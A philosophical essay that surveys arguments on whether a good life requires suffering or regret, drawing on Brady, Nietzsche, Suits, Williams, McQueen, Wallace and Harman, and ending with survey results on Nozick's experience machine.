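Brady adds that suffering can show other people what one values. He discusses the Gisu of Uganda, whose young men prove their commitment to the group by undergoing a very painful initiation without showing fear. Coplan and Battaly compare the rite to torture and worry about the ideal of manhood behind it. Brady grants that such practices vary widely in value, and he mentions gentler ones, such as making new members of a sports team sing a song. This example supports his critics more than it supports him, because if singing in front of teammates can show commitment, pain is at most one way of showing it.

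Brady's case is stronger for wisdom. *Why Suffering Is Essential to Wisdom* (Brady, 2019) argues that negative emotions keep our attention on what has gone wrong until we understand it, and that bad experiences make people reflect more than good ones do. He cites three studies by Weststrate and Glück, who linked wisdom to the habit of exploring difficult experiences for their lessons. He suggests that we would rather not examine our good luck. For example, a man who met the love of his life by bumping into her in a crowded pub doesn't like to imagine arriving ten minutes later.

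Some couples enjoy imagining it and tell the story at dinner parties. Even if wise people do tend to reflect on hard times, that doesn't show that wisdom requires them. Coplan and Battaly suggest that a person might examine her own prejudices out of curiosity, or because she wants to be better. Brady calls these very good points and says he should perhaps restrict his claim to knowledge of bad things. He adds that curiosity is partly frustration at not knowing.

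The restricted claim is plausible. Perhaps nobody fully knows what grief is like without having grieved. But one of the main reasons to want wise people to understand grief is so they can help those who grieve, and less of that help would be needed in a world with less grief.

### Remedial virtues

Stonestreet kept wondering, as she read the book, whether a world that never needed compassion or charity would be better than one that does. Such virtues are remedial, meaning they are good ways of dealing with something bad. Philippa Foot argued in "Virtues and Vices" (1978) that virtues in general are corrective, because each one helps where people tend to give in to some temptation or lack some motive. David Hume had already said something similar about justice, since he thought nobody would bother with rules about property if nature gave everyone all they could want.

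By 1980 doctors had eradicated smallpox. The disease had given people many occasions to show courage and to nurse the sick tenderly, but nobody wants it back for that reason.

Aristotle applied the same thought to the best life of all. In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says it would be absurd to picture the gods returning deposits or bravely facing danger. Praising their self-control would be a poor compliment, since they have no bad appetites. Yet he thought the gods were happier than anyone, and that their happiness consisted in contemplation. If he was right, the happiest life contains no courage and nothing that calls for it.

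But earlier in the same work he doubts that we wish our friends the greatest goods, such as becoming gods, because we want what is good for them as human beings. This gives Brady a reply to Stonestreet. Brady claims only that the good life is impossible without some suffering "for creatures like us", and he says outright that he isn't defending the amount of suffering there is. Stonestreet ends up close to this position. She suspects that a world without suffering might be better, but that its inhabitants would not be recognisably human.

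That may be true of a world with no suffering at all, but the phrase "creatures like us" covers both our psychology and our circumstances, and we can change many of our circumstances without becoming something else. People who have never had smallpox are recognisably human. So is a mother whose children all grow up, though this was rare for most of history. If we kept removing evils, we might eventually become beings with little in common with us now, but many of the changes before that point would make our lives better while leaving us human. Brady argues well that anyone alive today will suffer and will live better by responding well, but this gives no reason to think that a human life with less suffering would be worse.

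### Nietzsche on resistance

Friedrich Nietzsche goes further in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886). He tells the advocates of compassion that they want to abolish suffering, whereas he and his kind would apparently prefer it to be worse than ever. He also says that suffering alone has caused every improvement in humanity so far.

Nietzsche's claim could be about causes. Janaway (2025), in *Nietzsche's perspectives on suffering*, explains that Derek Parfit and Brady both read him as allowing that suffering can be bad in itself and still produce great things. On that reading, Nietzsche was surely exaggerating, since curiosity and play must have produced some improvements too. He would also have given us no reason to keep the suffering if something else could produce the same results.

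In *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), Bernard Reginster interprets Nietzsche's "will to power" as a will to overcome resistance. Niina (2014) summarises his reasoning in a critical study in Japanese, *Bernard Reginster のニーチェ解釈に対する批判的検討*. Anyone who wants to overcome resistance must want there to be some. Resistance blocks a person's desire for a particular thing, and a blocked desire brings suffering. So anyone who wants power in this sense must want suffering as an indispensable part of it.

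A climber might want to reach a summit and also want the ascent to be hard, so she doesn't take the cable car. The ascent can be hard for her only if she really wants to reach the top, because a cliff is no obstacle to somebody who is happy at the bottom. Once she is up, the resistance is gone, and she starts looking for a higher mountain. Resistance is a component of what she values, so no drug or better teacher could give her the same achievement without it.

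The argument is weaker where it moves from resistance to suffering. If "suffering" only means having a desire blocked, even solitaire involves plenty of suffering, and the claim that greatness needs it is true but uninteresting. The claim is more interesting if the word means an unpleasant experience that one wants to stop, but then a blocked desire is not enough to establish it. Brady argues in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering* that suffering is necessarily an experience, and people can experience an obstacle as fun. Janaway likewise remarks that the examples behind this reading of Nietzsche are limited and may not be standard cases of suffering.

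Janaway himself thinks Nietzsche didn't give suffering any one value. It always feels bad, but whether we have reason to want it or avoid it depends on whose suffering it is and what else it belongs with. Janaway concedes that this is hard to accept about Nietzsche's headaches, which surely gave him a reason to look for remedies. The headaches are also a problem for Reginster's reading. If overcoming resistance is what matters, writing in spite of them presumably made Nietzsche's books greater achievements, yet few of his admirers would have refused him a cure for that reason.

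### Difficulty in utopia

In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that every achievement has a difficult process and a product, which the person must bring about competently and not by luck alone. Something is difficult if it takes enough intense effort, so difficulty varies from person to person. Tying one's shoelaces can be an achievement after a stroke. The product needn't be worth much, as with a summit that the climber leaves after ten minutes, because an achievement's value lies largely in exercising one's reason and will.

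Brady cites Bradford against Coplan and Battaly, who suspect that people who seek out hardship are after strength and status. He thinks these people mostly want to achieve something, and that difficulty is a condition of doing so. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that achievement needs suffering, because effort is not a kind of suffering. People often choose effort when they could easily avoid it, and a child building a sandcastle may be trying as hard as she can and still not want to stop for lunch.

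Bernard Suits took this much further in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts rules against this because she wants to play golf. Suits then imagined a utopia where machines do all the work on request, nobody has psychological troubles, and nothing is left to discover. He thought people there would spend their time playing games. One of them, John Striver, builds a house although he could get one just by asking. Another, William Seeker, works on scientific problems whose answers he could look up.

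If Suits's utopia is possible, its inhabitants could have achievements in Bradford's sense without disease, poverty or danger. They would still be frustrated sometimes, such as when a carpenter's joints don't fit or an experiment fails. They would also have to care about the result. A chess player who doesn't mind at all whether she loses is hardly playing, and if she minds a great deal, losing will hurt. So the utopia needs people who are capable of suffering, but it doesn't obviously need anyone to suffer, because most people who lose a casual game of tennis are only a little disappointed and are still glad they played.

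Suits worried instead that people could not bear to think their lives were only games. At the end of the book the Grasshopper has a vision in which the utopians, troubled by this thought, persuade themselves that handmade houses are better, ban the machines and eventually forget that they ever had a choice. It is reasonable for them to want their work to matter, and perhaps a world with nothing left to discover would be poorer. But work can matter without anyone suffering from the lack of it. For over three hundred years mathematicians did not know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, and this troubled hardly anyone except the people trying to prove it.

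### A hard proof

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles worked on it for seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in June 1993. A few months later, a colleague checking the manuscript found a serious gap. Wiles spent about a year trying to repair it, much of that time with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he succeeded in September 1994.

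On Bradford's account, effort is essential to achievement. If a whole proof came to a mathematician in a dream, it would be just as good a proof, but a much smaller achievement, if one at all.

Wiles was also frustrated, getting stuck again and again, yet he later said in a BBC documentary that he had loved every minute of the first seven years. He was probably exaggerating, since people often remember experiences as better than they were. But he wanted to solve the problem, which is different from wanting the experience to stop. On Brady's definition, he may therefore have suffered very little in those years, even if being stuck was often unpleasant.

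He also risked wasting seven years of his career. This risk was inseparable from the difficulty, since nobody knew in advance that his methods would work. The risk would have been the same however much or little he worried about it.

In the last year, though, Wiles does seem to have suffered. He said in the same documentary that working in such an exposed way was not his style and that he had no wish to repeat it. The repair needed another year of hard work, but if much of his misery came from having the whole profession watching, that misery contributed nothing to the mathematics. If the colleague had told him privately about the gap before he announced anything, he could have made the same repair. Brady might say that the fear of public failure kept Wiles going. It may have helped, but he had already kept going for seven years because he loved the problem.

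An ultramarathon is a harder case because enduring pain is much of what makes it difficult, so a runner who felt none would have achieved less. Runners also mind the pain. Ninety miles in, almost all of them want the experience to end, and they are proud of carrying on anyway. Endurance of this sort logically requires suffering, so someone who values it above everything else can't have her best life without some. But it is much harder to believe that everyone's best life has to include that particular achievement, since people can achieve other things, such as proving theorems or building houses.

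## Whether a good life must contain regret

People sometimes choose to suffer, as when they run a hundred miles, but nobody sets out to do something she will regret. A person can regret only what has gone wrong, or at least could have gone better, so the question is whether she lives better by regretting it, and some philosophers think she never does.

### Twice wretched

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza argued in Part IV, Proposition 54 of his *Ethics* (1677) that repentance is not a virtue and does not arise from reason. He called a man who repents "twice wretched" because he gives in first to a bad desire and then to sadness. For example, a man who spends his rent money on drink and hates himself the next day suffers from the self-hatred as well as the loss of the money.

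Spinoza thought a fully reasonable person would be better off without regret, but he would have wanted most people to feel it. People rarely live by reason, he said, and for those who don't, repentance does more good than harm, as do humility, hope and fear. If they must go wrong, he thought they had better do so by feeling these emotions, since nothing could hold together a crowd that felt no shame or fear.

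Bittner (1992), in *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?*, argues that regret is never reasonable, because the damage is already done and regret only adds a second misery to it. McQueen (2017), in *When Should we Regret?*, explains that Bittner's reasonable person feels no pain over what she did but isn't callous, since she admits that she acted badly and pays close attention to what she did. She may even see the past more accurately, because regret can distort a person's view of it. A hedonist should find this view attractive, as long as losing the regret changes nothing else in the person's life.

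But losing regret may well change other things. McQueen thinks people who never felt regret would worry less about making mistakes, a claim experiments can test. He also doubts that someone can fully appreciate that he has acted badly without feeling anything. If a man apologises for running over your dog but says he doesn't regret it, you will wonder why he apologised.

Scarre (2017), in *The 'constitutive thought' of regret*, makes a similar complaint on behalf of victims. Bittner would allow someone who once did you a great injury to tell you that he did it but is "no longer in it". Scarre adds that people who have really reformed tend to regret their old behaviour more, because they now see what was wrong with it.

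Both replies are convincing about the people we know, but they leave open whether the pain itself matters or is just how human beings happen to feel when they take something seriously.

### A pill against remorse

A driver glances at his phone and hits a cyclist, who will never walk again. Suppose a doctor offers him a pill that removes the pain of remorse but not his memory, his belief that he did wrong or his intention to make amends. Should he take it?

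No real drug is as precise as the imaginary pill. Psychiatrists have tried using propranolol, a blood-pressure medicine, to weaken the emotional force of traumatic memories, with mixed results. The US President's Council on Bioethics worried in *Beyond Therapy* (2003) that such drugs could make terrible acts seem less terrible than they are. That is a good reason to refuse a pill that changes what the driver believes, but the imaginary pill doesn't do this.

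Bittner would have to recommend a pill that removed the pain of regret, and so would a hedonist if it had no bad effects. Many people would still think worse of a driver who took it on the evening he hit a cyclist. Part of the worry is practical, because he has not yet visited her or offered her any money, and good intentions often fade without the pain. Brady, who counts remorse as a virtuous motive, would expect them to fade.

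We can set that worry aside by supposing that the driver does everything he should. Even so, the cyclist might feel that he had let himself off. Her complaint seems reasonable, but it is hard to explain if remorse is only a means to making amends, because he has already made them. It is easier to explain if taking what he did to her seriously includes being pained by it.

But suppose thirty years have passed. He has paid for her care, he no longer drives, and he still wakes at four most mornings thinking about the sound of the crash. If he asked the cyclist whether he should take the pill now, she might well tell him to. So one can believe that remorse is fitting without believing that a person should feel it forever, or that more is always better.

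Whether or not he takes the pill, his case is like the remorseful thief's, because it would have been better still if he had left the phone in his bag.

### Harm without fault

Some regret doesn't involve wrongdoing. In "Moral Luck", an essay first published in 1976, the English philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. A bystander can also regret the child's death, but only the driver can regret having killed the child, a feeling Williams called agent-regret. We would rightly try to console the driver, but Williams thought we would also have some doubts about a driver who accepted the consolation too readily.

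For Williams, the thought at the centre of all regret was "how much better if it had been otherwise". Scarre argues that the driver can think this about his own conduct, even though he drove perfectly well, because he can still think it was a pity he took that road that morning. He needn't feel guilty, since he did nothing wrong.

In *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, Wojtowicz argues that people can regret what they did without regretting the result. He imagines a rifleman in a firing squad who believes that the convict deserved to die but still regrets killing him. Firing squads have often loaded one rifle with a blank so that each man can believe he didn't fire a fatal shot, which suggests that the men are troubled by killing the convict and not only by his death. In a milder example, you knock over a housemate's hideous vase and are glad it's gone, but wish someone else had broken it.

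McQueen disagrees with Williams about the lorry driver. He holds that a person should reject her regret about a decision if she had good reason to make it, given her values and the information available to her at the time. In his version of the story, the driver, Sarah, is alert, keeps to a sensible speed and brakes as soon as the child appears. She may be horrified and very sad, but she has nothing to reproach herself for and no reason to drive differently in future.

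He applies the same test to more ordinary cases. Sam loves trying new food, orders an exotic dish and gets sick, but her choice was good and she should not regret it. David knows that alcohol makes him tedious, but he drinks a strong cocktail to impress his date and is tedious. He should regret his choice. Kim, a 48-year-old banker, wishes she had spent her life as an environmental activist. She has reason to change jobs but not to regret her career, because at 25 she thought finance was a fine way to spend a life. Joe always wanted to study music but took physics to please his parents, so his regret is appropriate.

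McQueen develops this view in his book *Regret* (2024), where he defines regret as a painful feeling of self-reproach for a mistake in deciding. In a review of the book, Lewis (2025) explains that this definition lets McQueen deny that the lorry driver should feel regret while allowing him horror, distress, sadness and dismay. To some extent, then, McQueen and Williams disagree about the meaning of "regret", since the driver suffers terribly on either view. Their real disagreement is over whether the driver should feel something that a witness should not. Wojtowicz's examples suggest that he can feel this without falsely believing that he was at fault, and McQueen is surely right that the driver should not blame himself.

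McQueen's test also seems to excuse too much. Suppose a man of twenty thinks, after some reflection, that nursing is women's work, and leaves his sister to look after their dying mother alone. At fifty he is appalled. His choice fitted the values he had at twenty, so by McQueen's test he shouldn't regret it. McQueen can say the man should feel guilty instead, since he wronged his sister. Perhaps so, but then he is still in pain about his past.

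Lewis has a different objection, to McQueen's claim that the main function of regret is to motivate us to decide better in future. Lewis argues that regret makes us want to undo what we did, or at least to limit the damage. If you get someone's name tattooed on your arm after a few dates and regret it at once, you mostly want to get rid of the tattoo. If removal costs too much, you may have it covered with another tattoo or, failing that, wear long sleeves. Similarly, if you regret neglecting your first child, spending more time with your second doesn't make it rational to regret the neglect any less, whereas it is rational to stop fearing a dog once you have got away from it.

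This seems closer to what regret is like, and it explains how a dying woman with no more decisions to make can still have regrets. It also gives some support to Bittner's view. The neglected child has grown up, and if nothing can be repaired, her mother's regret is a wish to do something impossible.

### The lives one did not lead

*Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past*, a 2024 article in *Topoi*, responds to Bittner on this point by describing regret as a painful awareness that I am one particular person leading one particular life, and that the chance of leading a different one has gone for ever. If this is right, it makes little difference that nothing can be done, because regret is not mainly about what to do next.

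The view is appealing, and it fits Kim the banker better than McQueen's does. She may know that she decided well at eighteen and still be pained that she will never have spent her youth saving forests. But someone could understand that she has only one life without being pained by it. This awareness may be valuable, but we would need a further argument to show that it must be painful.

Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, describes regret still more broadly, as discomfort at how things are, or will be, when they seem worse than another possible state of affairs in light of something we value. It need not be about the past or anything we did. On this account, practically everybody has something to regret, since almost any situation is worse in some respect than a possible alternative. A woman who has just accepted a wonderful job in Lisbon can already regret the Sunday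 lunches with her parents she will miss.

Her regret would be easy to understand if she had made a mistake. It is harder to explain how she can rationally regret a choice she still thinks was best. Suppose moving to Lisbon is worth 10 to her and staying near her parents is worth 9. The two goods differ in kind, so the greater one doesn't include the lesser. She gains a career and a city, but neither makes up for losing her father's company on Sundays.

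Many philosophers have thought that it can be rational to regret giving up a lesser good for a greater one only if the two goods differ in kind. A contributor to a 1996 symposium in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, an online journal, gave the reasoning. If both goods were of the same kind, the greater would lack nothing that the lesser had, so there would be nothing to regret. On this reasoning, anyone who finds such regret rational would have to give up monism, the view that there is only one basic kind of good, and therefore hedonism, which is a form of monism.

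The symposium was about an article in which Hurka rejects that reasoning. Hurka (1996) argues that the forgone good has to be a different *instance* of something good, but not a different *kind*. In his main example, as Hooker (1996) retells it, you can give ten units of pleasure to one person or five to another. You rightly choose the ten, but the second person goes without her five, and the first person's pleasure doesn't include them. If you could instead give one person either a single pleasure or that same pleasure plus another, and you gave him both, you would have nothing to regret, because he gets the first pleasure either way.

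Hurka says the same about one person's pleasures at different times, and about pleasures that feel different, such as eating bagels and discussing philosophy. If he is right, hedonists can have regrets too.

Stocker (1996) thinks that Hurka has brought in plural values without admitting it. Stocker sees no reason to regret having watched *Fargo* at the 68th Street cinema when he could have had exactly the same pleasure at the one on 83rd Street. Hurka can agree, since he counts one person's pleasures as distinct only if they differ in how they feel or when they occur. But Stocker thinks that people, unlike cinemas, each matter separately, so a theory on which it matters who gets the pleasure already recognises more than one value. Hurka replies that a theory is monistic if it gives a single explanation of why all good things are good, and "because it is pleasant" explains why different people's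 pleasures are good, which seems the more natural way to count values.

McIntyre (1996) objects that it is a kind of error to regret a forgone option because it was better for somebody, since this ignores what we know about everybody else. Hurka answers that pluralists who regret an option because it offered more knowledge also ignore other considerations. He adds that one can wish the lesser good had existed without thinking that it would have been better overall.

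Hurka's general rule is that we should divide our love between goods in proportion to their value. Applied mechanically to the woman in Lisbon, this rule would make her regret about the lunches nine tenths as strong as her pleasure, and a run of excellent decisions would leave her nearly miserable. If she had also turned down jobs in Oslo and Turin worth 9 each, three regrets of 9 would overwhelm one pleasure of 10. But she could have had only one of these lives, so it makes little sense to regret missing all the others. Hurka also thinks, as Hooker reports, that regret should shrink as the chance of getting the other good becomes more remote, and that there are further reasons to keep it small.

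Suppose a reflective woman never decides badly and never harms anyone. She becomes a concert pianist, which is the best choice, and so she doesn't become a marine biologist, which she would also have loved. Scarre says that anybody who never feels agent-regret must either have done nothing or have acted unreflectively. That sounds right about most of us, but this woman has made no mistakes. If Hurka is right, it would still be appropriate for her to feel a small regret about the career she didn't choose.

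Regret wouldn't be compulsory. Nobody can think about every life she might have led, and if the pianist simply enjoyed the fish, she wouldn't be mistaken about the value of those lives. The attitude Hurka defends doesn't have to be painful either, because it is basically a wish that the other good existed too. If she wishes this cheerfully, she isn't feeling regret in the usual sense. Hurka also thinks that appropriate attitudes are good in themselves, so an appropriate regret might improve her life a little even if it hurts. But if a cheerful wish is just as appropriate, it would improve her life by the same amount without the pain.

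### What one loves and what it depended on

Williams's other famous example in "Moral Luck" is a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his wife and children in France and goes to the South Seas to paint. He can't know in advance whether he will succeed. If he fails, he will have nothing but regret, but if he succeeds, Williams argued, he won't be able to regret leaving in any fundamental way, because the work that gives his life its meaning depended on it. Williams thought success would justify the choice for him in retrospect, although his family could still complain about how he had treated them.

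The philosopher R. Jay Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, denies that anything later can justify the choice. If a friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport and the plane crashes, you will be very glad he broke it, but he still should have kept it. Wallace agrees with Williams, however, that a person's later attachments can make some regrets impossible. They exclude what Wallace calls all-in regret, a wholehearted preference that one had acted otherwise, much like an intention to undo the act if one could. A person can be pained by what she did without regretting it in this sense.

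Wallace's central example comes from Derek Parfit. A fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child, though she should wait because she is far too young to look after one properly. Once she loves her daughter, she can't wish on balance that she had waited, because then this daughter would not exist. Wallace calls this the affirmation dynamic, in which loving someone or something unconditionally commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for it to exist.

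The cook whose restaurant failed is in the same position. If her daughter exists only because of the bad lease, she can be sorry about the debts and the sleepless winter, but on Wallace's view she can't regret the lease all-in.

Thomas Nagel, reviewing Wallace's book in the London Review of Books in 2014, describes another of its cases, an amputee who devotes himself to sport and competes in the Paralympics. If that is what gives his life its meaning, he can't wish on balance that he had kept his leg. Wallace thinks the man can consistently still want to protect his children's legs. And being glad of something doesn't always rule out regretting what led to it. A father can admire the firefighter who rescued his children and still regret the carelessness that started the fire, because he would much rather there had been no fire and no rescue.

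Gauguin's case is harder than the young mother's. Her daughter has the most reason to complain about her decision, but is glad to be alive. Gauguin's wife and children have no such reason to be glad, and they still have claims against him even when his paintings turn out well. So Wallace thinks Gauguin should be deeply ambivalent, with strong reasons both to affirm deserting them and to regret it.

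Wallace then argues that most of his readers are in Gauguin's position. Their work and comforts depend on universities and other institutions that, he thinks, would not exist in their present form without great injustice. He calls this the bourgeois predicament. The predicament gets worse further back in history, since almost anyone's ancestors may have met because of a war or a famine. If loving your husband commits you to affirming whatever was necessary for his existence, it may commit you to affirming a massacre. Wallace admits that such things can't be worth affirming, and calls his conclusion a modest nihilism. He finds some truth in Nietzsche's idea that we can affirm our lives only if we would will the whole of history to happen again.

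Nagel finds this extravagant. He thinks it "pathologically pessimistic" to suppose that a just world would have no universities like Berkeley, though he grants that a fairer world would leave rich people with less to spend. He also proposes a statute of limitations, under which we can take much of the past as given and keep our affirmation and regret for what came after. Wallace, in *Replies*, answers that any such cut-off would be arbitrary. If the mother's love commits her to affirming a decision she made at fourteen, it is hard to see why a similar commitment should end after two hundred years.

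Other critics object to an earlier step in the argument. James Lenman points out that the girl's child could have existed without the early birth, if somebody had frozen the embryo and implanted it ten years later. Wallace agrees that she can wish for that, but he replies that if she had actually decided to wait, her daughter would never have been born. Lenman and Karen Jones both suggest that we can love people without taking any view on whether the events that produced them should have happened. Wallace admits he is sometimes tempted to agree, but he thinks such detached love would be too much like appreciating a work of art.

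Another argument makes his conclusion less alarming. A mother who would refuse to undo a seventeenth-century war if undoing it meant her daughter would never exist might also refuse to give up her daughter to save ten strangers. Nobody would say that she approved of the strangers' deaths or thought the world better for them. She is partial to her child. If affirming the war means only that she wouldn't give up her daughter to undo it, then she does affirm it, but she hasn't judged that the war was good or that a good life needed it.

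### Being glad afterwards

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, shows why such gladness is a poor guide to what one should do. People rely on it all the time, often sensibly. Harman wonders whether to see a film or work on her paper, realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and so she works. But the fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way that she should have a child now, because she will love it and be glad she had it. Her reasoning is flawed, even though her later gladness would be reasonable and would not rest on a mistake.

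Harman traces the error to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, if you expect to have a reasonable preference in the future, and don't expect to be a worse judge by then, you should have the preference already. The matching principle about beliefs is plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and a future self who knows at least as much as you do is a sort of expert. But a preference can be reasonable because of whom you love, and that changes. The girl doesn't yet have the mother's reason to be glad, because there is no child for her to love.

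If the girl waits and has a son in her twenties, she will be glad of that too, and will be unable to wish that she had started at fourteen. So she can expect to be glad whatever she does. Harman thinks it would still be unreasonable for her not to wait, because her life will go so much better if she does.

Harman makes the same point about parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they will probably come to love a deaf adult whose character has been shaped by deafness, and they won't wish he had turned out a different person. She thinks their later preference is entirely reasonable but gives them no reason to refuse the implant now. Many deaf people would dispute her assumption that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, and she acknowledges that it is controversial. But her criticism doesn't depend on it, because the parents would be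 glad afterwards whether or not deafness was worse. Their gladness therefore can't settle whether they should refuse the implant.

The argument applies to people who say they wouldn't change a thing about the worst year of their lives. Harman writes that after a terrible experience has given someone new character traits, she may reasonably prefer that it happened, although it would have been unreasonable to want it beforehand. When the cook says at seventy that she is glad her restaurant failed, we should believe her, but we shouldn't conclude that failing was better for her than succeeding would have been, let alone arrange for her students to fail. An AI that judged its policies by whether people later approved of them could make the same mistake.

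McQueen thinks later regret doesn't show that a decision was wrong, just as Harman thinks later gladness doesn't show that it was right. Some choices, such as having a first child, change what a person cares about in ways she can't foresee. He also thinks she shouldn't count the possibility of later regret against such a choice.

### Regret in the best life

Regret over error requires a bad decision, and a life with the same goods and better decisions would be better. Avoiding every error wouldn't require timidity, at least by McQueen's standard, because a bold choice that turns out badly may still have been a good one. For actual people, though, trying to avoid every error can do more harm than the errors would. Someone who spends a month investigating each second-hand purchase will rarely regret one, but will have wasted much of her life. So the best life a person can attain probably includes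 a few careless choices. Some regret about them may be useful, but only as a means of doing better.

Agent-regret over blameless harm requires somebody to get hurt, which makes the world worse and usually also the life of the person who caused it. A person could rule out causing such harm only by never driving, operating on anyone or raising a child, so the best life will include the risk of agent-regret. But a lucky person can run that risk for a lifetime without harming anybody.

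The history that produced us is also a matter of luck, and nobody alive today has been lucky in it. Anyone who knows how the modern world came about has reason to be pained by much of that history, even if Wallace is right that they can't wish it all undone. This pain could be part of the best life available to someone born now, but it would have no place in the best possible world, because no one there would owe their existence to massacres.

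Regret over forgone goods is the kind most likely to occur in an otherwise perfect life, because it requires only that a person can't do everything worth doing. Better decisions, better luck and a better past would not remove the reason for it. A much longer life would help, since the pianist could take up marine biology at ninety, but she still wouldn't have spent her twenties at sea. So the best life could well contain some regret of this kind. It would seldom amount to suffering in Brady's sense, because few people who feel a pang over a career they didn't pursue badly want the feeling to stop. A pianist who feels no such regret may have just as good a life, provided she can see that a life in marine biology would have been good too.

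## What people judge about imagined lives without suffering

The arguments about pianists, lorry drivers and spectators at *King Lear* rely on judgments about imagined cases. Philosophers made most of these judgments until about 2010, when researchers began putting some of these cases to students and online volunteers. The case they have used most concerns a life with as much pleasure as anyone could want.

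### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted by stimulating your brain. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would really be floating in a tank. He asked whether you should plug in for life.

Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. If only pleasure were good for us, as hedonists believe, refusing would be a mistake, so he concluded that something matters besides how our lives feel from the inside. He suggested that we want to do things, not just experience doing them. He also suggested that we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind, and that we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

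None of these is a wish for suffering. The cook whose restaurant failed could order a machine life that includes a bad lease and a miserable winter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a later version in which Nozick added an optional random device for people who want some uncertainty. The machine's owners could easily add suffering, but most people who refuse the machine would presumably still refuse. Someone who refuses might also gladly accept a real life, with her real friends, in which nothing ever hurt.

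### The right to be unhappy

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) comes closer to the question of suffering, because its characters live in the real world. The state has abolished families and serious art, and it conditions people from birth to like their jobs. When they feel low, they take soma, a drug with no hangover. John, known as the Savage, grew up outside this society reading Shakespeare. Near the end, he argues about this society with Mustapha Mond, one of the ten men who run the world.

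Mond says everyone has a monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenalin and provides all the benefits of fear and rage without the inconveniences. John says he likes the inconveniences. He wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond answers that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, and adds the right to grow old and ugly, to have syphilis and cancer, and to be tortured. After a long silence, John says he claims them all.

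A right to be unhappy doesn't make unhappiness good, just as one can defend the right to smoke without recommending cigarettes. Most of what John first asked for was things other than suffering, such as poetry and freedom. Mond brings in syphilis, and John accepts it because the novel gives him no other way to have them. Huxley came to see this as a fault, and wrote in a 1946 foreword that if he rewrote the book he would offer John a third choice, a sane community. People there could presumably still read *Othello* and be cured of syphilis.

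John's remark about the inconveniences is harder to explain away. He doesn't want fear without danger, and he seems to dislike soma for a similar reason, because it calms people no matter what has happened to them. Like Brady, he wants his feelings to fit his circumstances, but that gives him no reason to want something to grieve about.

### Leaving a machine

Nozick didn't test his prediction. In a 2010 paper, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives so far in an experience machine because of a mix-up. They could go back to reality, or stay and forget the conversation. In a passage that the McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) quotes, they learn that any past unpleasantness served only as a preface to greater pleasure, like queueing for concert tickets.

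De Brigard told one group nothing about their real lives, and 54% of them chose to leave, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. So did 13% of those told they were really in a maximum security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is a single person. With groups this small, the only clear result is that people were less willing to leave if their real life was in prison.

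It is still surprising that half of them turned down Monaco. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes some of the evidence for this bias. When experimenters gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then offered a free swap, only about 10% swapped. In another study, some electricity customers had a reliable, expensive service and others had a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60% of each group preferred the service they already had, and 6% wanted the other group's.

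Part of the explanation is that people give a possible gain only about half the weight of an equal loss. Suppose that only pleasure matters, that your present life is worth 100 and that a life in the machine would be worth 150. Plugging in means giving up the 100 to get the 150. If losses count double, this feels like

$$-2 \times 100 + 150 = -50$$

and you refuse. Now suppose that your present life, worth 100, is in the machine and that Monaco would be worth 150. The sum is the same, so you stay where you are. A person who cared only about pleasure could therefore refuse both to enter a machine and to leave one, and neither refusal would show that she valued reality.

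The philosopher Basil Smith objected that staying put needn't be irrational. As Weijers (2019) explains the objection in *There's No Place Like Home*, a student who leaves for Monaco loses everyone she has ever known and every place she is used to. It makes sense to want to keep them. Likewise, a mother who refused to exchange her children for slightly more cheerful ones would not be making a mistake about value.

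### Choosing for Boris

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to write a version that avoided the bias. He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. In the version he thought least biased, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. The students had to say which life would be best for Boris from now on, ignoring effects on anyone else.

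*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) objects that the machine has an unfair advantage because life in it is "vastly more enjoyable". Someone who valued both pleasure and reality might choose it for the pleasure. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that its character, Boris, would be equally happy in the machine or outside it.

In a newer American survey, reported in *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked one group about entering a machine themselves. He told a second group that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

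| Choice | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original, for oneself (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Boris, machine more enjoyable (Weijers) | 77 | 55% |
| Boris, both lives equally happy (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
| Newer version, for oneself (Weijers) | 140 | 42% |
| The same, family and friends already in machines (Weijers) | 101 | 68% |

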